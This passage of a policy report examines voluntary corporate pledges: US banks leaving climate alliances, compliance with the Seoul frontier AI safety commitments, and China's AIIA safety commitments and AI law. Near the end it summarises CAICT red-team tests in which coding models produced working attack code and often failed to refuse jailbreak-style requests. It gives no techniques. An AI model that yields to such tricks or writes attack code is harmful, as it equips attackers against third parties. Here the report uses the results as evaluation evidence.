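Evidence covering many departures comes mainly from industrial pollution. The economists Duchin, Gao and Xu studied American companies that sold polluting plants under environmental pressure. The buyers tended to face less pressure, and pollution did not fall after the sales, although the sellers' sustainability ratings improved. This suggests that a sale often doesn't reduce the harm, but it doesn't show that buyers usually behave worse. The plants also remained under American law, so the result may not apply to a country under military rule.

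A firm still has reasons to leave. It may be responsible for what it does even if somebody else will soon do the same thing. Google's decision to stop removing search results for the Chinese government mattered morally, whether or not users could see more as a result. Leaving can also make abuse harder, because the government has to find a new partner, build its own filters or accept worse technology. And a firm that has given up a profitable market is more believable when it next threatens to leave one.

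These arguments apply unevenly to the three cases. When Google left, China had to rely more on its own filters, but it already had them. Sudan's government lost nothing obvious, since several companies wanted Talisman's share. Telenor's departure from Myanmar may even have benefited the army's associates, because a working national network with 18 million users sold for $105 million, less than $6 per user. The credibility argument fits Google best, although Dragonfly weakened it. Telenor's claim to credibility would be stronger if it had left without passing on its customers' data.

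### American banks and their climate pledges

Banks offer the clearest recent example of firms leaving initiatives as a group. Their pledges concerned climate change and the effects of large construction projects, which are quite different from AI safety or censorship. But the banks were private firms under political pressure at home, and many left within a short time.

The Equator Principles, which banks set up in 2003, are standards for judging the environmental and social risks of projects such as dams and pipelines. In March 2024, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were no longer listed as signatories. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported for Reuters that all four said the principles would continue to inform their work. Politics may not be the whole explanation, since the banks left after the initiative changed its governance and its rules for signatories, according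 to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*.

The political pressure is easier to see in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Its members, nearly 150 at the peak, promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Republican politicians attacked the alliance, and some alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citi and Bank of America left in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Morgan Stanley followed on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan on 7 January. The banks gave no official reasons, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*, but climate groups linked the timing to Trump's coming inauguration.

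Canadian banks left next, then banks elsewhere. In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep its members by giving them more flexibility. In August it suspended its activities and asked members to vote on turning it from a membership body into a set of guidance. They agreed, and the alliance shut down on 3 October, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Its guidance remains public, but the alliance no longer has members to hold to that guidance.

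Each departure probably made the next one easier, because a bank attracts less attention when others have already left, and the label is worth less to those that remain. But the six banks that left within five weeks were also all reacting to the same election, so they might have left at about the same time even if none had watched the others.

The threat of leaving had weakened the alliance well before anyone left. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that several large American banks might quit over stricter enforcement of the targets. The alliance then clarified that it would not impose additional requirements. An initiative that needs its largest members can find it very hard to discipline them. The same is true of an AI pledge that would look empty without two or three leading developers.

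In the earlier model, S, the benefit of being on the list, did not affect whether a signatory kept its word, but it does affect whether a firm stays in the initiative. Republican attacks on membership could turn S negative, so that a bank suffered for being on the list whatever it did about emissions. It could avoid this by leaving and still keep its own climate targets. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that five of the six banks did keep them, at least on paper, while Wells Fargo dropped its goals. Sierra Club considers the surviving targets too weak. They are also easier to change quietly now that no alliance is monitoring them.

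### When the option to leave strengthens a pledge

The option of leaving a country limits what its government can do to a firm. Suppose leaving would cost the firm L, mostly in lost business, but would preserve its reputation for keeping its word. The firm can then honour the pledge either by staying and refusing the government, at a cost of c + G (the cost of compliance plus the government's penalty), or by leaving, at a cost of L. It keeps the pledge if R + pF, its reputation gain plus the expected sanction for a breach, is at least as large as the smaller of these two costs.

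The private firm in the earlier example had an R + pF of 9 and broke its pledge because staying and refusing would have cost 11. It would leave and keep its pledge if leaving cost 8, but would still break it if leaving cost 12. A firm that earns a small share of its income in a country is therefore better able to keep a pledge there than one that depends on that country.

The threat of leaving may also protect the pledge, even if the firm stays. A government that wants to keep the firm has to set its penalty low enough that the firm would rather stay than leave, which in this example means no more than 2. This works only if the firm is hard to replace. Sudan had other oil companies waiting, and the Pentagon had rival AI suppliers when it broke with Anthropic. A government in that position can let the firm go.

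Being able to afford an exit does not help a firm much if it has to leave behind what it promised to protect. Telenor could sell its shares, but it could not get its customers' records or its local employees out of the army's reach. It needed to deal with this before the coup, for instance by storing less data in the country or agreeing in advance how to close the business, because afterward every way of leaving put somebody at serious risk.

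State-owned firms can leave a foreign country, as Telenor did, if their owner agrees, but they can seldom leave to escape the owner's control. A private company may be able to move its headquarters to another country, at great expense, if its shareholders approve. In a state-owned company, the controlling shareholder is the government that the managers would be trying to escape, and it can replace them early in the attempt. TII has even less freedom to leave because it is part of a government body. Its researchers can resign and move abroad, but the government would keep the institute, its computers and its models.

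A government can, however, tell a firm it owns to leave an initiative. If the firm's pledge conflicts with that government's demands, the firm may therefore be able to abandon the pledge but unable to leave the country to keep it.

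## Who signed the Seoul frontier AI commitments, and who delivered?

A firm that signed the Seoul commitments has little reason to leave them, because the text contains no penalty for ignoring them. But outsiders can easily check one of the promises, which was to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one by that March, and no public list shows that any of the other eight has published a full framework since.

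### What the signatories promised

AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, reproduces all eight paragraphs of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments centre on thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that a firm would not accept without first reducing the risk. Each firm sets its own thresholds, gives examples of intolerable situations and checks how close its models are to those thresholds. It also decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. It may carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can keep the risk that low, the firm promises not to develop or deploy the model.

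Each firm makes the judgments itself throughout, and it can later change its approach if it publicly explains why. The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer that has fallen behind can argue that the thresholds apply to none of its models, though it still promised to publish a framework.

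The commitments mention home governments in several places. When firms assess risks, they should consider the results of tests by their home governments, among others. They should set thresholds with "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". Firms may keep some details from the public if publishing them would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should still share those details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body".

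For a private firm, these passages involve a government that is an outsider, although it has interests of its own. TII is owned by the same government that advises on its thresholds, may test its models and receives the confidential details. That government will know enough to stop a bad launch if it wants a careful laboratory, but nobody else is in a position to object if it wants the model.

The advice on thresholds could also hide an override. Suppose TII planned to withhold any model that gave a novice useful help with a biological weapon, but its owner wanted to withhold only models that helped experts. TII could adopt the looser threshold and release a model that helped novices but not experts, without breaking its promise.

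### Who published a framework

01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia have joined the original 16 signatories, most recently on 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a Californian research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which firms have published such policies. The table sorts the list's December 2025 record by each firm's tie to a government.

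| Tie to a government | Signatories | Published | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned | TII (United Arab Emirates) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| State-linked | G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Private, China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Private, United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Private, elsewhere | Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

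G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group with a sovereign fund among its shareholders. Zhipu is harder to classify, because funds run by Chinese local governments have invested in it. The two firms that partly delivered are IBM, which summarised its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Little had changed by late 2026. The March and December editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) list the same twelve publishers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which they were still revising in February 2026 or later, Stelling, Murray and colleagues named the same six firms as having published no framework. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and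 still lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories without a published framework. The evidence on 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and TII is older, so one of them may have published since.

Zhipu, however, said in a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute that it had published its framework and was still putting it into practice. It may have meant an internal document, but neither METR nor the institute lists a public one.

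DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou that never signed the Seoul commitments, released the newest framework from a Chinese developer on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with rivals. A model weaker than the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) needs only to pass the ordinary safety assessment. DeepSeek needs approval from a new ethics committee to release the weights of anything stronger. The committee has at least seven members, drawn mainly from DeepSeek's own departments. For a model at the frontier, there must also be a sufficient margin between its remaining risk and the company's red lines. DeepSeek says it will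 not release a model if the risk is unacceptable.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek will test such models without the filters that protect its own online service, since those filters are not released with the weights. The policy is only days old, and DeepSeek has published just a summary of it. Still, it covers much of what Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised and have not visibly done.

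### One of five against eleven of fifteen

Of the five Chinese and Emirati signatories, only G42 published a framework, or 20%. Of the other 15, 11 did, or 73%.

Such small groups could differ by luck. If 12 of the 20 firms are publishers, 896 of the 15,504 ways to pick five firms include at most one publisher, so a random pick would do at least as badly as the Chinese and Emirati group about 6% of the time. If either MiniMax or TII had also published, that figure would be about 21%, and the gap would be unremarkable. Counting IBM's and Samsung's partial documents as delivery instead lowers it from 6% to about 1%. The gap is probably more than luck, but the groups were chosen after seeing who had published, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

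The comparison is also mostly between countries. All three Chinese signatories are private or mostly private. The two firms with the clearest ties to a state are both from Abu Dhabi. One published a framework and the other did not, so their government evidently did not forbid frameworks.

TII's owner apparently did not insist on a safety framework, though it could easily have ordered the institute to write one. This counts against the expectation that state owners help enforce pledges, at least for this owner and this pledge. TII may have an internal plan, or may think its models are too far from the frontier to need one, but it promised to publish a framework.

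### Size, distance from the frontier and domestic law

Company size explains some of the gap. The firms without frameworks are all much smaller than Google or Microsoft, and a small firm may have nobody to spare for writing one. Among the smaller start-ups outside China, Cohere and Magic published frameworks, while Inflection and Mistral did not. Two of four is much worse than 11 of 15, though better than none of three in China. Size cannot explain why IBM and Samsung stopped halfway. A minimal framework also does not take many people to write, judging by how little some of the published ones contain.

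Being far from the frontier is a better excuse for some firms than for others. Inflection had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and 01.AI later stopped training the largest models, so neither had much left to set thresholds for. But Naver, Cohere and Magic were not leading the field either, and they published safety frameworks. The excuse is weakest for Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index largely by capability and included Zhipu without an exception, while it made an explicit exception to keep DeepSeek, whose models were then outside the top ten.

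Domestic law came too late to explain who published first. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models can show they comply with the law by following a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The EU's obligations began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, after all twelve firms had published. Some firms may have anticipated the laws, and the laws have probably encouraged the longer versions several firms have issued since.

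The European rules may explain part of Mistral's silence. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it may have given officials a framework that the public cannot read. That depends on how much computing power Mistral used to train its models, because the EU's safety duties apply only above a threshold, currently 10^25 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A private handover would satisfy the EU code but not the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

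Chinese firms face rules that direct information to officials more than to the public, such as a requirement to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities. In the 2025 survey, Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its unacceptable-risk threshold. OpenAI and xAI said they had no policy of notifying any outside body in that situation. Zhipu may therefore share more with its government than some firms that published frameworks share with theirs, although outsiders cannot check this.

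The Chinese state also writes safety frameworks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, has guidelines for developers and principles for grading risks. A Chinese firm might therefore see little need for its own framework, particularly if it has also signed the domestic AIIA commitments. But DeepSeek's policy shows that Chinese developers can publish one.

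Little information about individual models reaches the public in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, nine of which had results by launch. The firms may have run tests privately, and the 857 releases must include many minor models that the Seoul text would not have covered. The count also has no Western comparison group.

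A home government may even want more restraint than the firm does. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reported that Tang Jie of Zhipu was arguing for openness as the route to AI security while Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. If Beijing imposed them, Zhipu might keep a model off the international market because the state directed it to, whatever the firm had promised in Seoul.

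Authoritarian government or state ownership does not easily explain why firms missed the deadline, because Mistral and Inflection, both private firms in democracies, missed it too. There is no evidence that a government told any of the six firms to stay silent, so they look more like free-riders than firms whose governments overrode their commitments.

### An earlier test in the United States

American firms had made similar promises before Seoul. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately, agreed on 76% of the scores,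 and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero. The average for protecting weights is given as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but only 17% matches the individual scores in the text.

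These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to disclose their defences against theft. Even so, the pattern resembles the split between easy and demanding promises among Global Compact members. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that counted as sharing information with the government.

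None of the 16 companies was Chinese or state-owned, and the government that had asked for the commitments wanted them kept. The study therefore gives a rough, low baseline for how well private firms keep their commitments when under no pressure to break them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the others. Peer pressure may have raised the members' scores, though they were also the largest and best-funded developers.

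Ten of the companies with White House scores also signed the Seoul commitments. Inflection had the lowest score of the ten, at 36.7%, and is the only one that METR lists as having published nothing for Seoul. A firm's general habits may predict its record on a new pledge better than the pledge's wording does.

### What the frameworks contain

A company can publish its framework on time and still leave out the central promise. METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* lists nine published frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

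The gap between countries is smaller under the stricter test. One of the five Chinese and Emirati signatories (20%) published the promise that matters most, as did five of the other 15 (33%). When the test was only whether a firm published something, the shares were 20% and 73%.

Some of those promises have since weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the July 2026 index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The index did not cover Microsoft or G42.

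Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks in more detail. They work, or worked, at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

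| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. But a young industry would probably compare badly with aviation on almost any such test.

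G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It scored 38% on risk governance, second only to Anthropic and slightly above OpenAI, though good governance on paper means less if a state shareholder can overrule it. A firm with close ties to a state can evidently write a framework that compares well with those of private American companies. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They published their reasoning for each score, so sceptics can check it, but a firm advised by its assessor should be expected to score well.

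### The July 2026 grades

The table shows the results beside the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The index covers testing, safety research, incidents and public disclosure as well as frameworks. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

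| Company | Home country | Seoul record | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Published | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | United States | Published | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent) | Published | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | United States | Published | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Signed only | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
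| Alibaba Cloud | China | Did not sign | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | United States | Published | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | Did not sign | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | France | Signed only | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The failing grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European firm. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, but the American scores ranged from 0.65 to 2.66, so nationality is a poor guide to a company's grade. None of the nine is state-owned, so the index cannot be used to test the effect of state ownership.

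The scores offer a small test of what signing achieves. Zhipu, which signed but did not publish, scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, scored 0.87. Mistral, which also signed but did not publish, scored 0.33, while DeepSeek, which never signed, scored 0.47. Signatories that failed to publish did not score clearly higher than firms that had promised nothing, even though the reviewers gave some credit for signing. This is consistent with free-riding, but four companies are too few to settle the matter.

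The grades warrant some caution because they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The indicators include answering the institute's own survey, which only one of the three Chinese companies did, and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese firms purely by Western habits of disclosure. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese firms' ratings mostly reflected that regulation, and one called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". Between the editions, the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators, so small changes in a score mean little.

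### From a published framework to a withheld model

A firm that publishes a framework shows that it has considered severe risks and is willing to let outsiders read its conclusions. Publication also makes a later breach easier to detect. For instance, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, so Stelling and colleagues could point out that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

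xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version of the framework, released the next month, no longer contained them. Outsiders could notice the change because xAI had published the framework, but they had no way to stop it.

A carefully written framework may still leave the firm free to do as it likes. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. California's fines could make published promises harder to ignore, but the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. None of the nine elements METR compares across frameworks is a procedure for responding to a government order to release a model.

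A firm delaying or withholding a model to its real disadvantage would be better evidence that a promise binds. Liu reports two recent cases that come close. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to improve its safeguards. Both delays fit what the companies promised in Seoul, although they might have made the same decisions without that pledge. Liu mentions no government pressing either company to go ahead, so the delays are evidence of restraint under competition, but little evidence of what the companies would do under state direction.

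## What do China's own AI safety commitments require, and who enforces them?

The 17 companies that signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and computer systems, tell the public about risks and do safety research. None promised to hold back a model that proved too dangerous. Nobody has formal power to punish a signatory for breaking its commitments, but the think tank that follows up on them belongs to a government ministry. Some analysts therefore expect pledges like these to turn into law.

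### Six commitments and 17 signatories

Under the first of the six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company names a leader responsible for safety and sets up a team to assess risks. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate safety measures" when it releases a model openly.

The second commitment is to have experts attack a model to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. For large models, the testing priorities are general reasoning and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, and they do not include whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks.

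The third and fourth commitments deal mostly with ordinary computer security. Companies agree to encrypt their operational data, watch for tampering with their training data, and regularly try to break into their own systems. The fifth is to disclose their safety practices and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks. The sixth is to research newer risks, including those from robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

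A company that sells AI to banks or hospitals would have to do much of this anyway. Testing before every update takes time and could be costly, but the text does not stop a signatory from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limits | Each firm sets baselines, with no stated consequence for exceeding them | Each firm sets thresholds, and does not develop or deploy a model it cannot keep below them |
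| Data and infrastructure | Two of the six commitments | Less detail |
| Open models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific promise |
| Publication | Disclose safety practices, with no deadline | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Home government | Not mentioned | Advises on thresholds and may receive confidential details |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the wording of the two texts so similar that he thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He suggested that the Chinese text leaves out red lines because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, a few years after a harsh crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, but it is his inference.

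Three of the 17 companies (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) also signed in Seoul, so they have promised to stop at a threshold, even if they have not published one. The other 14, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, made no such promise in either set of commitments. DeepSeek, one of the 14, later made one in its own policy of December 2026.

Two of the signatories, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, are state-owned. The other 15 are private, although some have state investors. Two firms are too few to compare state-owned and private signatories, and no published record shows how either has carried out the commitments. Their state owner's public instructions on AI have been about growth. According to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025), China Mobile leads a national platform to speed up AI development, under guidance from the state-assets commission SASAC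 and several ministries.

The AIIA commitment on personal data would do little to stop a government from demanding that data. Signatories promise to restrict access to "authorized use only", and a demand made under China's intelligence law would presumably count as authorised. The AIIA commitments as a whole contain hardly anything that the Chinese government would need to override.

### The ministry, the think tank and the alliance

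The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance.

Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the pledge particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities. Unlike most sponsors of voluntary pledges, CAICT also tests AI models, helps write national standards and advises the ministry. A company that ignores CAICT's questions may annoy people who will later help decide what the company must do.

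However, China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, not this ministry, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. A company can disappoint CAICT without directly risking its permission to run a chatbot.

The government's priorities can also weaken a pledge. In July 2025 a revised version of the commitments appeared in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the government backed the network mainly to take part in international discussions, while its immediate priority at home was economic growth. The network had no budget or staff of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary from later that year. It could hardly have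 policed 17 large companies, so any enforcement would have to come from CAICT or the ministry.

### Do Chinese pledges turn into rules?

Singer's main evidence comes from 2019 and 2020, when working groups in the alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. He says these recommendations were the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

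The pledge came before the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes, which took effect in January 2023, so it could have influenced both. But the Cyberspace Administration led the drafting of both sets of rules, with the industry ministry as a partner. It may have drawn on the alliance's work, or it may have reacted to the same public worries about addictive apps and faked videos. Showing that the pledge mattered would require tracing particular clauses from the pledge to the rules. It would also help to know how many of the alliance's pledges led to nothing, since one success could easily be a coincidence.

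In this example, the rule came between one and four years after the pledge. With a similar delay, the December 2024 commitments would become law between early 2026 and late 2028, so it is too early to say the pattern has failed.

China still has no general AI law. The government announced plans for one in 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature promised only more research, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that three groups of legal scholars had published drafts by April 2026. Zhou Hui, who led one of the groups, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of systems that threaten human survival. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law now.

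If companies expect a pledge to become law, they have a reason to comply early, because hiring a safety team in advance is easier than rushing to build one after a regulator asks for it. This would make the pledge more effective than its lack of penalties suggests, but it would also make its omissions more important. The AIIA commitments don't require companies to withhold a model, so a company preparing for a law based on them would have no reason to prepare for that requirement.

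### What the signatories have disclosed

CAICT quickly followed up by asking signatories to provide details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used in safety tests. It pointed to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged the companies to share their own methods for judging risk. Concordia AI saw this as a sign that CAICT was serious, although the commitments had no binding enforcement.

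The results appeared in July 2025 on a website run by CAICT and the alliance. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, the site summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies. Readers therefore could not check whether China Mobile tests its models more thoroughly than Tencent, or whether a particular company had done nothing.

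The website also listed five new signatories, including the phone maker Honor and the telecom equipment company ZTE, which brought the total to 22.

The revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), keeps the first five commitments almost unchanged. The sixth now includes preventing misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it does not define, and no longer mentions agents or robots. A new seventh commitment covers international co-operation and public education. The revision still sets no threshold at which a company must stop. CAICT said it would next work with signatories on disclosure and on testing to verify what they had done.

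AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round, but there is little evidence that it refused to renew its promises. A refusal would be a warning about the whole initiative, because DeepSeek was then China's best-known AI developer. The revised framework was issued in the name of the network's members, whose founders included no AI company, and the published text lists no corporate signatories. Concordia AI described the five new companies as joining the original 17, which include DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have stayed away from the launch, or nobody may have asked it to sign a new text, but neither would mean that it had withdrawn from the original commitments.

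The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams, as the first commitment requires. They also found Alibaba Cloud more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. ByteDance, which signed through its cloud subsidiary, had a new safety department by October 2026, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Any of these companies might have taken these steps without the pledge.

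The evidence on testing is less encouraging. In November 2025 CAICT published its own tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all companies that had signed the commitments. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Testers without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards.

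These results show that a signatory can test its models, as it promised, without making them hard to misuse. Weak safeguards are therefore not proof that a company broke its promise, and some of the 15 models may also be older than the commitments.

CAICT has usually published its test results without naming the models, which protects companies from embarrassment. It could make the pledge much stronger by publishing the names, which would not need a new law. In the earlier model of a firm's decision, this would raise both the chance of detection and how much a firm loses if it is caught.

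Chinese industry bodies have added more pledges. In July 2025, CAICT, the financial technology company Ant Group and several international partners issued four principles for open-source models, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). Thirteen companies signed the alliance's commitments on the safety of AI agents in early February 2026. TechNode reported that the China Internet Association released a pact in July 2026 on how agents handle personal data, with Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba among its 31 initial signatories.

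The agent commitments are an early example of how pledges and official rules interact. An agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security followed in March. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely, while the alliance began testing the security of the cloud companies that host it. Alarm over OpenClaw explains the speed of the official response better than the pledge does, even though the response came within weeks of the pledge. Standards for agents were also already being drafted.

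### What Chinese law requires

The most important binding rule for Chinese chatbots is a 2023 regulation on generative AI. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering it to the public in mainland China. Banned output includes content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. If a company refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service.

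No voluntary pledge gives anyone such power over a launch. But the regulation does not cover research or systems a company uses only internally, so a developer could train a model with dangerous abilities and use it in-house without filing anything under it.

Officials also look for different dangers than the Seoul signatories had in mind. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still focus more on information security and political content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. CAICT's 2025 report likewise observed that Chinese safety tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very great but seemed unlikely soon.

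A national standard on AI incidents follows the same approach. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the standard covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades incidents by four levels of severity. It classifies an AI system sharing hacking techniques as a content problem. The standard does not explicitly address the most extreme risks, although officials could use the same reporting channels for them.

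This may be changing. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, though its tests for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects. President Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a public speech that July. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known reference to that risk in connection with AI, but it was unclear whether he meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. In September TC260 issued the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance, and it gains force mainly if regulators adopt its ideas or TC260 turns them into standards that officials use.

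The newest legal measure came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would ban the export of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict the export of AI tools that look for security flaws. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the wider revision they belong to would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters already have to register some transfers while the ministry prepares the final rules.

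The draft has a large gap as a safety measure. It covers deploying models that contain restricted technology in other countries, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign user could use a powerful hacking model through a Chinese company's website even if the company could not export the model. The company could at least monitor that user and close the account, which it cannot do once somebody has downloaded the weights.

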